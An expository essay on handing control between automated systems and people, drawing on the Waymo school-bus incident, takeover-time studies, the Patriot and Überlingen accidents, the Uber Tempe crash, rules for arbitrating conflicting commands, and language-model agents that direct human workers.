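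At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, one of them right behind the Waymo car, but nobody crashed.

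The car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and his office says this case casts doubt on that. The software can check whether a suggested path is clear by looking for a cyclist or a child in the way. A person's answer to a factual question is much harder to check, because the software requests that answer when its own assessment is uncertain.

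Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated pictures. Lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation, because the assistant worked in Michigan and Waymo's staff without US licences are overseas. Outdated pictures also seem unlikely, because the bus's signals were on before the question and were still on afterwards. The preliminary account gives no reason for the mistake. The assistant may have had a poor view of the bus or answered too hastily. Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage haste.

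Remote staff are not known to have been involved in most of Waymo's school bus incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, describes a software fault in 3,067 vehicles. A car would stop for a bus, calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on. Waymo installed a fix in November 2025, two months before the wrong answer in Austin.

The correction may not have been enough. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the correction. NHTSA will examine what caused the later incidents. It should distinguish remote assistants' wrong answers from software errors, because a software update can't correct an assistant's mistake unless the update changes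 what the car does with the answer.

Waymo says that none of the Austin incidents led to a collision and that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Insurance Journal, 2026). It also says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The safety board's investigation is still open. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

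Waymo could meanwhile keep a car stopped at a possible school bus until two assistants, who can't see each other's answers, agree that the signals are off. If 5,000 encounters a week needed a second check lasting 45 seconds, the extra work would take about 63 hours, or roughly 0.5% of the weekly hours worked with 70 assistants on duty at all times.

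## Handing control from a machine to a person

A robotaxi stopped for a school bus can wait for a remote assistant's answer, but a car that is still moving when its software meets a situation it can't handle may have only a few seconds to pass control to a driver. This handover takes several steps, and a delay or mistake in any of them can lead to an accident.

### The steps of a handover

Suppose a car steers itself along a motorway at 100 kilometres per hour while the driver uses a phone, as the manufacturer allows. The lane markings end ahead, and the software can't continue without them.

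| Step | What happens | Time in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The software finds that the lane markings end ahead | 0.5 s |
| Alert | A chime sounds, and the driver notices it and looks up | 0.6 s |
| Rebuild the picture | The driver checks the road and mirrors while putting down the phone and reaching for the wheel | 1.8 s |
| Decide | The driver chooses between steering and braking | 0.7 s |
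| Act | The driver turns the wheel or presses a pedal | 0.5 s |
| Confirm | The car releases control, and the display shows that the driver has it | 0.5 s |

The times for the individual steps are only illustrative, but the four steps from the alert to the driver's first action add up to 3.6 seconds, during which the car travels 100 metres. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports that total as the average for people holding a device in the experiments it collected.

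Much of the delay in taking control can be physical. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to notice and understand the alert. Keeping a phone in a dashboard holder may therefore save more time than making the alert louder.

The last step is easy to overlook. If the car stops steering while the driver thinks it still is, nobody is in control. A similar misunderstanding contributed to the loss of an American fighter aircraft in 2003.

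### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the alert, or from the event that required action, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

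They also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies:

| Difference between the conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| An alert instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
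| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual alert | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The first row shows that a long takeover time isn't always bad. Drivers with more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, while very fast responses often involve harsh braking or steering.

An average also says little about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, include an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these drivers' times followed a log-normal curve, which has such a tail, the results would be:

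| Time available | Share of drivers who would need longer |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 29% |
| 7 s | 8% |
| 10 s | 1.2% |
| 15 s | 0.06% |

If a car gave these drivers 7 seconds, one in twelve would have too little time, although the average driver would have more than enough. Some of the slower drivers could probably have hurried, since the situation in that experiment was not urgent. But the measured time ended at the first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedal, before the driver had dealt with the hazard.

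Simulators may also give misleading times. Only five of the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used real cars. From 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the experiments. The people in those cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a customer who was reading would take control.

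### Why people who only watch respond late

A person can be slow to take over even when not distracted by a phone. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to make or recommend decisions. When the program failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

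Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a change from active to passive thinking. People who choose a route themselves have to compare the alternatives and remember why one is better. When a program chooses for them, they can see the same information without making that comparison, and they have to start it from the beginning if the program fails.

Attention also fades when nothing happens. After US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq, Major General Michael Vane emailed the Army's researchers for advice on keeping crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the email in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) and considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly vigilant while they monitor an automated system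 for long periods. A more reliable machine can make people less vigilant, because they have less reason to expect trouble. It can also worsen the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence suggests that it is wrong, is a different problem from responding too slowly. An operator who watches the screen all day may believe the word "missile" when it appears, respond immediately and still do the wrong thing. More time helps a driver who looks up from a phone too late, but it helps the operator only if there is other evidence to check and a reason to check it.

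### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and guided missiles against aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. This is the same change from approval to veto that separates levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The Army adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Its first crews had instructions not to use the automatic mode, but the Army came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

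During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, investigated Patriot's performance in the war. Its public summary and Hawley's account explain much of what happened.

The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence. Friendly aircraft carried equipment that was supposed to identify them by answering a coded radio signal, but the Board found that this equipment performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

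Crews could see little that would expose a wrong classification. According to the Board, a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Other radar systems did not reliably share or match their data with Patriot's, and some batteries had only a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters. The displays were also better suited to heavy missile attacks than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Crews therefore had to check Patriot's classification mainly against other information from Patriot, which they had been trained to trust.

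After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could check again before the system fired. Standby prevented firing, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The order removed that safeguard, and the first available launcher fired. As the Patriot missile neared the expected target, its own seeker found the F-18 instead.

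Hawley thinks the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The director had not yet meant to accept the machine's answer, so this was not simply automation bias. The order authorized the machine to fire, but no one confirmed that this was intended. A display showing "READY WILL FIRE" before the crew changed the setting might have prevented the mistake.

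The Board's public summary doesn't state how many seconds either crew had to object. In automatic mode, a crew can stop an engagement before launch or abort the missile in flight. A ballistic missile 60 kilometres away, travelling at 1.5 kilometres per second, would land in 40 seconds. If Patriot has to fire 25 seconds before impact, the crew has 15 seconds to notice the track, question it and stop the launch. A telephone call to ask about friendly aircraft could easily take longer.

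An Army inquiry thought the director should have aborted the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight, because the crew had done what its training and commanders encouraged. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he is not a neutral judge, but the Board also found that operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software.

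The Board also points to the large number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would show about four false missiles for every nine real ones, so almost a third of the missiles on the screen would be friendly aircraft. Even a very low error rate can make an alarm untrustworthy when real attacks are rare.

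The automatic mode also had benefits. The Board counted at least eight of the nine engagements as successes, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Returning every decision to the crew might have saved the two aircraft, but it might also have let some of those missiles through. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of military accidents, uses the Patriot shootings as one of four cases to trace accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. This fits Hawley's view that the Army adopted Safeguard's automatic mode without properly considering how different Patriot's work would be.

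### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software. Its one operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

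| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, with no collision predicted | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
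| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and often treated her as a new, stationary object. The designers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The handover failed at its first step because the software did not detect that it had reached its limit until 1.2 seconds before impact.

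The next problem was that Uber had suppressed braking for one second, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision completely, not just to make the impact less severe.

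The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. If the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits on braking force and how quickly it could build up, it would have hit the woman at about 30 miles per hour instead of 39. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 22. She would also have had a little more time to get out of the way.

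The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The driver could respond to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that its software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A warning when the radar first detected the woman would probably have left enough time to stop, but one 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late if the driver had again needed three seconds.

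The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had done little to prevent such inattention. The company had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Even with so few checks, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018, so it had good reason to expect the problem. It had no dedicated safety manager. Five months before the crash, it had removed the second operator from its cars, which allowed it to run more of them.

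Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British test with a dummy and a bicycle, the car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

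The investigators listed two other contributing factors: the woman had crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs, and Arizona had done too little to oversee the testing.

### Earlier alerts

Designers can give people more time by warning them earlier. Liang and colleagues propose adjusting the warning to each driver and situation:

time available = predicted takeover time + safety margin

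If a car predicts that a driver who is reading will need 4.3 seconds to take over, and it adds a margin of 5.7 seconds, it has to alert the driver 10 seconds before it reaches its limit. But drivers who get warnings long before they can see a problem may treat them as false alarms. Liang and colleagues therefore expect a longer margin to improve safety up to a point and then reduce it. They have not established the best margin, and a wrong prediction about a sleepy driver could be dangerous.

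Early alerts work best for limits that the car can find on a map, such as the end of the area where its software can drive. At 100 kilometres per hour, a 10-second warning has to begin 278 metres before the hazard. The long-range radar on Uber's car reached 180 metres, or 6.5 seconds at that speed. Newer sensors may reach further, but none can give 10 seconds' warning of a child who runs out from behind a parked van.

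### Active tasks and practice

Giving people part of the work can keep them thinking about it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 study, explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and aware. For example, a navigation system could offer two routes, let the operator choose, and then steer along the chosen one.

Any task given to a person while the machine is in control has to involve the situation they may need to take over. Uber's operators had to record unusual events on a tablet, which kept them busy but made them look away from the road. They were also supposed to hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. This would have let them reach the controls sooner, but it would not have made them think about where a pedestrian was going.

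After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. These changes make long distractions less likely. But a camera that tracks where operators look cannot detect whether they understand what they see, so it works better against phone use than against the passive thinking that Endsley and Kiris described.

Practice helps too. In one experiment, drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, though this gain may fade over months without another takeover. Practice also has to include unfamiliar failures. Hawley criticises the Patriot crews' training for relying on routine drills, and says the Army moved people to other jobs before they became experts. The Army later added exercises based on the 2003 shootings and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Crews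 still made similar mistakes in tests when they met situations they had not practised.

To counter automation bias, crews need evidence from a source other than the machine they are checking. The Board recommended repairing the identification equipment, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. A battery could also be set to fire automatically only after a second radar at another site confirms the missile, because interference at one site is unlikely to create the same false track at both. This would require much better data links than the batteries had in 2003.

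### Machines that reach a safe state alone

A machine that can make itself safe doesn't depend on a quick human response. When Uber's car reached the edge of its mapped area, it was supposed to alert the operator and then slow down if she did not take over. In the Tempe simulations, Volvo's system sounded its warning 2.5 seconds before impact, probably too late for an operator who needed three seconds. It began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, which usually prevented the collision. Automatic braking is therefore better protection than an alert against sudden road hazards.

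Unnecessary braking can also cause crashes. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times, though the NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. After Uber stopped suppressing emergency braking, it reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, so this result may not apply on faster roads.

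Some machines have no state that is safe for everyone. If a Patriot battery holds its fire, it protects friendly aircraft but may let a missile reach the people it is defending. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission. No more missiles came for Patriot to shoot down during the war, so it is unknown whether the new rule would have led to deaths on the ground.

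## Whose command takes effect when computer and person disagree

After a handover, only one side should be in control. In many systems, though, a person and a computer can both give commands at the same moment, and the designer needs a rule for commands that conflict. There are four basic rules:

| Rule | What takes effect | What the designer assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | The command of whoever has control at that moment | Both sides know who has control | Both act, or neither does |
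| Precedence | One side's command whenever the two differ | That side is the better one to follow in a disagreement, and everybody knows the rule | That side is wrong, or somebody follows the other |
| Veto | One side's command, unless the other blocks it | Doing nothing is safe, and there is time to object | The objection comes too late, or blocks something necessary |
| Blending | A weighted average of both commands | Anything between two safe commands is also safe | The average is dangerous |

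Either the computer or the person can hold the veto. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots*, a 2020 paper, describes "safeguard operation", in which a robot stops its operator's unsafe commands to prevent a collision. The paper criticises this for intrusively interrupting the operator and proposes smoothly blending human and robot control instead. A veto also needs a safe way to do nothing. A cart can stop in a corridor, but an airliner can't stop in the air. People who hold the veto need time and independent information, which the Patriot crews lacked.

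### How blending can steer into an obstacle

Designers often use blending for powered wheelchairs and remotely operated robots. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, gives the usual formula, which in simpler symbols is:

u = a·h + (1 − a)·m

Here h is the person's command, m is the machine's, and u is the command that reaches the motors. The person's weight, a, is between 0 and 1. When a is 1 the person has full control, and when a is 0 the machine does, so *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching control between them as a special case of blending.

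Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a pillar. The person steers 10 degrees left and the machine steers 10 degrees right. If left is negative, equal weights give:

u = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0

Either command alone would have avoided the pillar, but their average steers the chair straight at it. Unequal weights may not help. If the chair has to turn at least 5 degrees to miss the pillar, it will hit the pillar at any value of a between 0.25 and 0.75.

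Blending works well when the person's and the computer's commands are similar, such as left turns of 8 and 12 degrees. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports that blending is still among the most widely used methods but tends to fail in cluttered spaces.

Trautman traces the problem to a machine that picks a single best path before taking the person's command into account. He proposes keeping several possible paths and choosing one that is both safe and close to what the person wants. In a simplified version, each path f gets a score:

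score = machine's rating of f × exp(−(h − f)² ÷ 2γ)

The number γ sets how far the machine may depart from the person's command. Suppose γ is 200, and the machine rates the right-hand path at 0.6, the left-hand path at 0.4 and straight ahead at 0. If the person is steering left, the left-hand path keeps its rating of 0.4, while the right-hand path's rating drops to 0.22. The chair goes left, although the machine alone would have gone right.

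Another remedy is to change the person's command only as much as safety requires:

minimise |u − h|, where u must be safe

If the person steers 10 degrees left, the chair turns 10 degrees, but if the person steers only 2 degrees left, it turns 5. This suits people's wish to stay in control. The method in the 2019 paper is also meant to respect that wish, by keeping the robot's behaviour as close as possible to their commands. But safety depends on how accurately the machine has mapped the obstacles.

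### Force feedback

A machine can also push on the steering wheel or control stick so that the person feels its command. Engineers call this haptic shared control. The person's force and the machine's still add together, so equal pushes in opposite directions cancel out, but the person feels the disagreement at once and can push harder or give way.

In *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020), 15 men drove a simulator in which a motor on the steering wheel guided them along the lane. The researchers limited the motor to 5 newton metres so that a driver could always overpower it. In effect, the driver's steering takes precedence if the driver is paying attention.

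The strength of the machine's steering guidance can also vary. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) used sensors on the forearm to estimate how firmly drivers gripped the wheel. When the guidance weakened as the grip tightened, drivers steered with less force and smaller movements. Strong fixed guidance gave mixed results. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, grip strength did not differ between the types of guidance, perhaps because drivers needed longer to adapt.

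In a later simulator experiment, 18 people made double lane changes, both while attentive and while distracted. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) found that guidance that adapted to the driver's forearm muscles reduced workload and the risk of leaving the lane, compared with fixed guidance or none. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel. This helps when the machine steers correctly, but a distracted driver is also unlikely to notice its errors.

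These are small studies of tasks in which the driver and the machine had much the same goal. They provide little evidence about what happens when the driver steers toward one side of an obstacle and the machine steers toward the other. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive HapticShared Control Paradigms* (2020) does cover steering around an obstacle, with a machine that yields when the driver steers firmly enough, but the driver was a computer model.

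### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. A computer and an air traffic controller had given the Tupolev's crew opposite orders. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

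Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It uses radio signals to track nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. At high altitude it warns the crew about 48 seconds before that point and orders a climb or descent about 35 seconds before it. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent. The investigators describe the system as semi-automatic because the pilots have to carry out the orders.

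The jets were both flying at about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles.

| Seconds before the collision | TCAS | Air traffic controller | Crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Warns both crews of traffic | | The Tupolev's crew has already seen the Boeing |
| 43 | | Instructs the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | The Tupolev's commander orders a descent |
| 36 | Orders the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb | | Both aircraft start to descend |
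| 29 | | Repeats the instruction, then gives the wrong position for the Boeing | The Tupolev continues down |
| 22 | Orders the Boeing to descend faster | | The Boeing descends faster |
| 13 | | Does not hear the Boeing's report | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | Orders the Tupolev to climb faster | | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order again |
| 0 | | | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

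As with the wheelchair, either plan would probably have worked if everybody had followed it, but combining the two was dangerous. TCAS called for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If both crews had responded within the expected five seconds, each aircraft would have moved about 750 feet, leaving them about 1,500 feet apart. If the Boeing had instead stayed level while the Tupolev descended, the gap would have been about 1,100 feet.

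### Why the crews obeyed different orders

Only TCAS gave the Boeing's crew an order, so they never had to choose. The captain was alone at the controls because the copilot had gone to the lavatory about a minute before the collision. The captain could hear the first instruction to the Tupolev, but it ended just as the TCAS order to descend sounded in his own cockpit. The investigators thought he probably didn't have time to work out what that instruction meant.

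The Tupolev's crew heard the air traffic controller first and had begun to descend when TCAS ordered a climb. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the TCAS order, but the commander, an instructor, replied, "He is guiding us down." Four seconds later the controller repeated the instruction to descend, which seemed to confirm the decision. The investigators believe the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

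The commander may not have known that TCAS would normally send the other aircraft the opposite way. The crew had studied the system but never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised with it, but not in exercises where an air traffic controller contradicted it.

Written rules didn't settle the matter either. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but also called air traffic control and looking out of the window the most important protection against collisions. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, let pilots use their best judgement. TCAS was supposed to take precedence in an emergency, but a conscientious pilot could read these documents and conclude the opposite.

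The air traffic controller in Zurich knew nothing about the TCAS orders. His radar screen updated every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. By then he had turned to another screen to deal with a late Airbus, believing he had solved the problem.

He was also working without his colleague, who was resting. Managers had tolerated this practice for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. It had also cut off the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him 11 times, but could not get through. A Swiss court later convicted four of the company's employees over the accident.

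### New rules and software

In October 2002 the German investigators recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even if an air traffic controller contradicts it, unless that would be too dangerous. International rules now give TCAS this precedence. The international name for systems like TCAS is ACAS, short for airborne collision avoidance system. *ACAS Regulation and Procedures* also lists a 2011 European Union regulation on operating procedures.

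The software needed to change too. The version on both aircraft, 7.0, could reverse an order if a crew flew the wrong way, but only under these conditions:

- At least nine seconds had passed since the first order.
- At least four seconds remained before the predicted collision.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- The new direction would produce a larger gap than the old one, and one of more than 100 feet.

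These conditions prevented frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. But the two jets descended at almost the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, so the system did not reverse its commands. Eurocontrol found in a simulation that a modification developed before the accident would have triggered a reversal. The aircraft would then have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

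Engineers had known about the weakness. Eurocontrol's *SIR Final Report* (2004) gives a mid-2002 estimate that late reversals in which the other aircraft flew against its order would happen 4.7 times per million flight hours in Europe. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped test the software, a revised version of the change was proposed in 2004. Nearly ten years after the collision, Eurocontrol's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) was still introducing pilots to the version that corrected the fault.

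Version 7.1 also replaced a confusing order, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", with "Level off". The old order meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some did so faster. Drozdowski, of Eurocontrol, reports as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots responded to it incorrectly. Giving a machine precedence therefore helps only if people understand its commands under stress. A 2025 European Union regulation requires large turbine aeroplanes to carry version 7.1 or a newer system, ACAS Xa.

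An autopilot can remove the delay and the misunderstanding by carrying out the order itself. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes such a function on Airbus aircraft, and SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* sets out requirements for automatic responses. The Boeing at Überlingen took 12 seconds to reach the required rate of descent after its captain switched off the autopilot. An automatic response could be quicker, but pilots who can disconnect it can still follow the wrong instruction.

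The German investigators also wanted aircraft to report TCAS orders to the ground automatically. The Boeing's crew could not report by radio until 23 seconds after receiving their order, partly because the frequency was busy. If an automatic report had arrived with the next radar update, it would have appeared about three seconds before the air traffic controller repeated his instruction. That might have stopped him, but he would have had very little time to notice and understand the message.

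Crews do not always follow the new rule. In an incident reported by Swiss investigators in 2013, one crew obeyed TCAS at first, then followed air traffic control instead. The two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. Airlines can check recorded flight data for such behaviour, using guidance in IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*.

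### When a machine should have precedence

A machine that is usually right may still be wrong in many of the cases where a person disagrees with it. Suppose the machine and the person each choose between the same two actions, the machine is right 99 per cent of the time and the person 95 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 5.9 per cent of cases, and the machine will be right in 84 per cent of those. If a wrong machine command does more than about five times as much harm as a wrong human one, following the person is better when they disagree.

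The argument for giving TCAS precedence rests on coordination as well as accuracy. The jets were approaching each other at about 365 metres per second, and at night neither crew could judge the other's height or path by eye. TCAS recalculated the danger every second. It also coordinated the two aircraft, which neither crew could do. Even a pilot with excellent judgement has to know which way the other aircraft will go, so a rule that everybody follows can be safer than two good individual decisions.

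The arguments against giving the machine precedence are serious. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, the radio device that answers its signals. It can also give a harmful order if the other crew disobeys. The Boeing's crew died even though they followed every order, because their system kept telling them to descend while the Tupolev was descending too. People who must always obey may also learn to stop looking for mistakes, as the Patriot crews did.

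Giving TCAS precedence can also leave pilots little time to object, like the ambulance dispatcher who had only 10 seconds to object to an assignment. The German investigators wanted pilots to follow TCAS while keeping final responsibility for the flight, but pilots may have only a few seconds to recognise an order that would endanger the aircraft.

Giving the computer's command precedence is easiest to justify when the action is narrow and well tested and there is no time to consult anyone. TCAS fits fairly well. It gives no orders to climb or descend when the aircraft is close to the ground, and a ground-collision warning takes precedence over its orders. A computer that picks ambulance crews is different, because a dispatcher may have information the computer lacks and there is often time to ask.

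A right to refuse can also have limits. Under German guidance in force in 2002, pilots who rejected a TCAS order were never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. If the Tupolev's crew had stayed level, the Boeing's descent would have put about 750 feet between the two aircraft.

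## Language-model agents that direct human workers

A language-model agent is a program, built on a large language model, that plans and acts through tools such as email, payments and messages. It can write a new order for almost any job, whereas TCAS can give pilots only a few fixed orders, such as "climb" or "level off". If the job requires physical work, the agent can also look for somebody to hire.

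### Calling a person as a tool

An agent usually acts by calling other software. It has a description of each tool it can use, which might say that a weather service takes the name of a town and returns a forecast. The agent sends a request, waits, and uses the result to choose its next step. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these descriptions and requests that lets one agent use tools from many suppliers.

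An agent can call on a person as it would a software tool such as a weather service. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing each person by their capabilities, information and authority. Suppose an agent manages rented flats, and a tenant reports a dripping tap. The agent might describe a local plumber as someone who repairs taps, has keys to the building and may spend up to $50 without asking. It asks her to inspect the tap by 3 p.m. and return a photograph, then continues with other work. When she replies that she has replaced a worn washer for $8, the agent records the cost and messages the tenant.

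In this design, the agent breaks a job into small tasks. It calls a person when a task needs a skill that software lacks, a fact that only the person knows, or a decision that the agent has no right to make.

Programs sent small tasks to paid strangers through websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk long before language models could plan a job. Tang and colleagues trace their proposal to this crowd work, including VizWiz, a 2010 system that let blind people photograph something, ask a question about it and get an answer from online workers almost immediately. Programmers usually fixed the steps of such systems beforehand, whereas a language-model agent can decide during the job whom to ask and for what.

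An agent can start directing people with only email. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, let one of them run a small shop in its office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent could email requests for physical help to Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses. Andon Labs staff occasionally came by to restock the shop.

People and software behave differently at every stage of a call:

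| Stage | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Functions and the data they accept | Skills, knowledge, authority, working hours and physical limits |
| Request | Exact values | Instructions, a deadline and, ideally, a reason |
| Wait | Usually seconds | Minutes to days |
| Result | Data in a fixed format, or an error | A message, a photograph, a question, a counter-offer or a refusal |
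| Second request after no reply | Often harmless | May send two people to the same job |

Because the wait is long, the agent must keep a record of what it asked for and why. It also needs protection against duplicates, like the numbered orders that kept a factory cart from fetching the same tray twice.

An agent that treats a worker's refusal as an ordinary error may repeat the request or offer more money until somebody accepts. But a plumber, for example, may have refused to work on a tap because there is wet wiring beside it. The agent should find out her reason before it sends the job to someone less careful.

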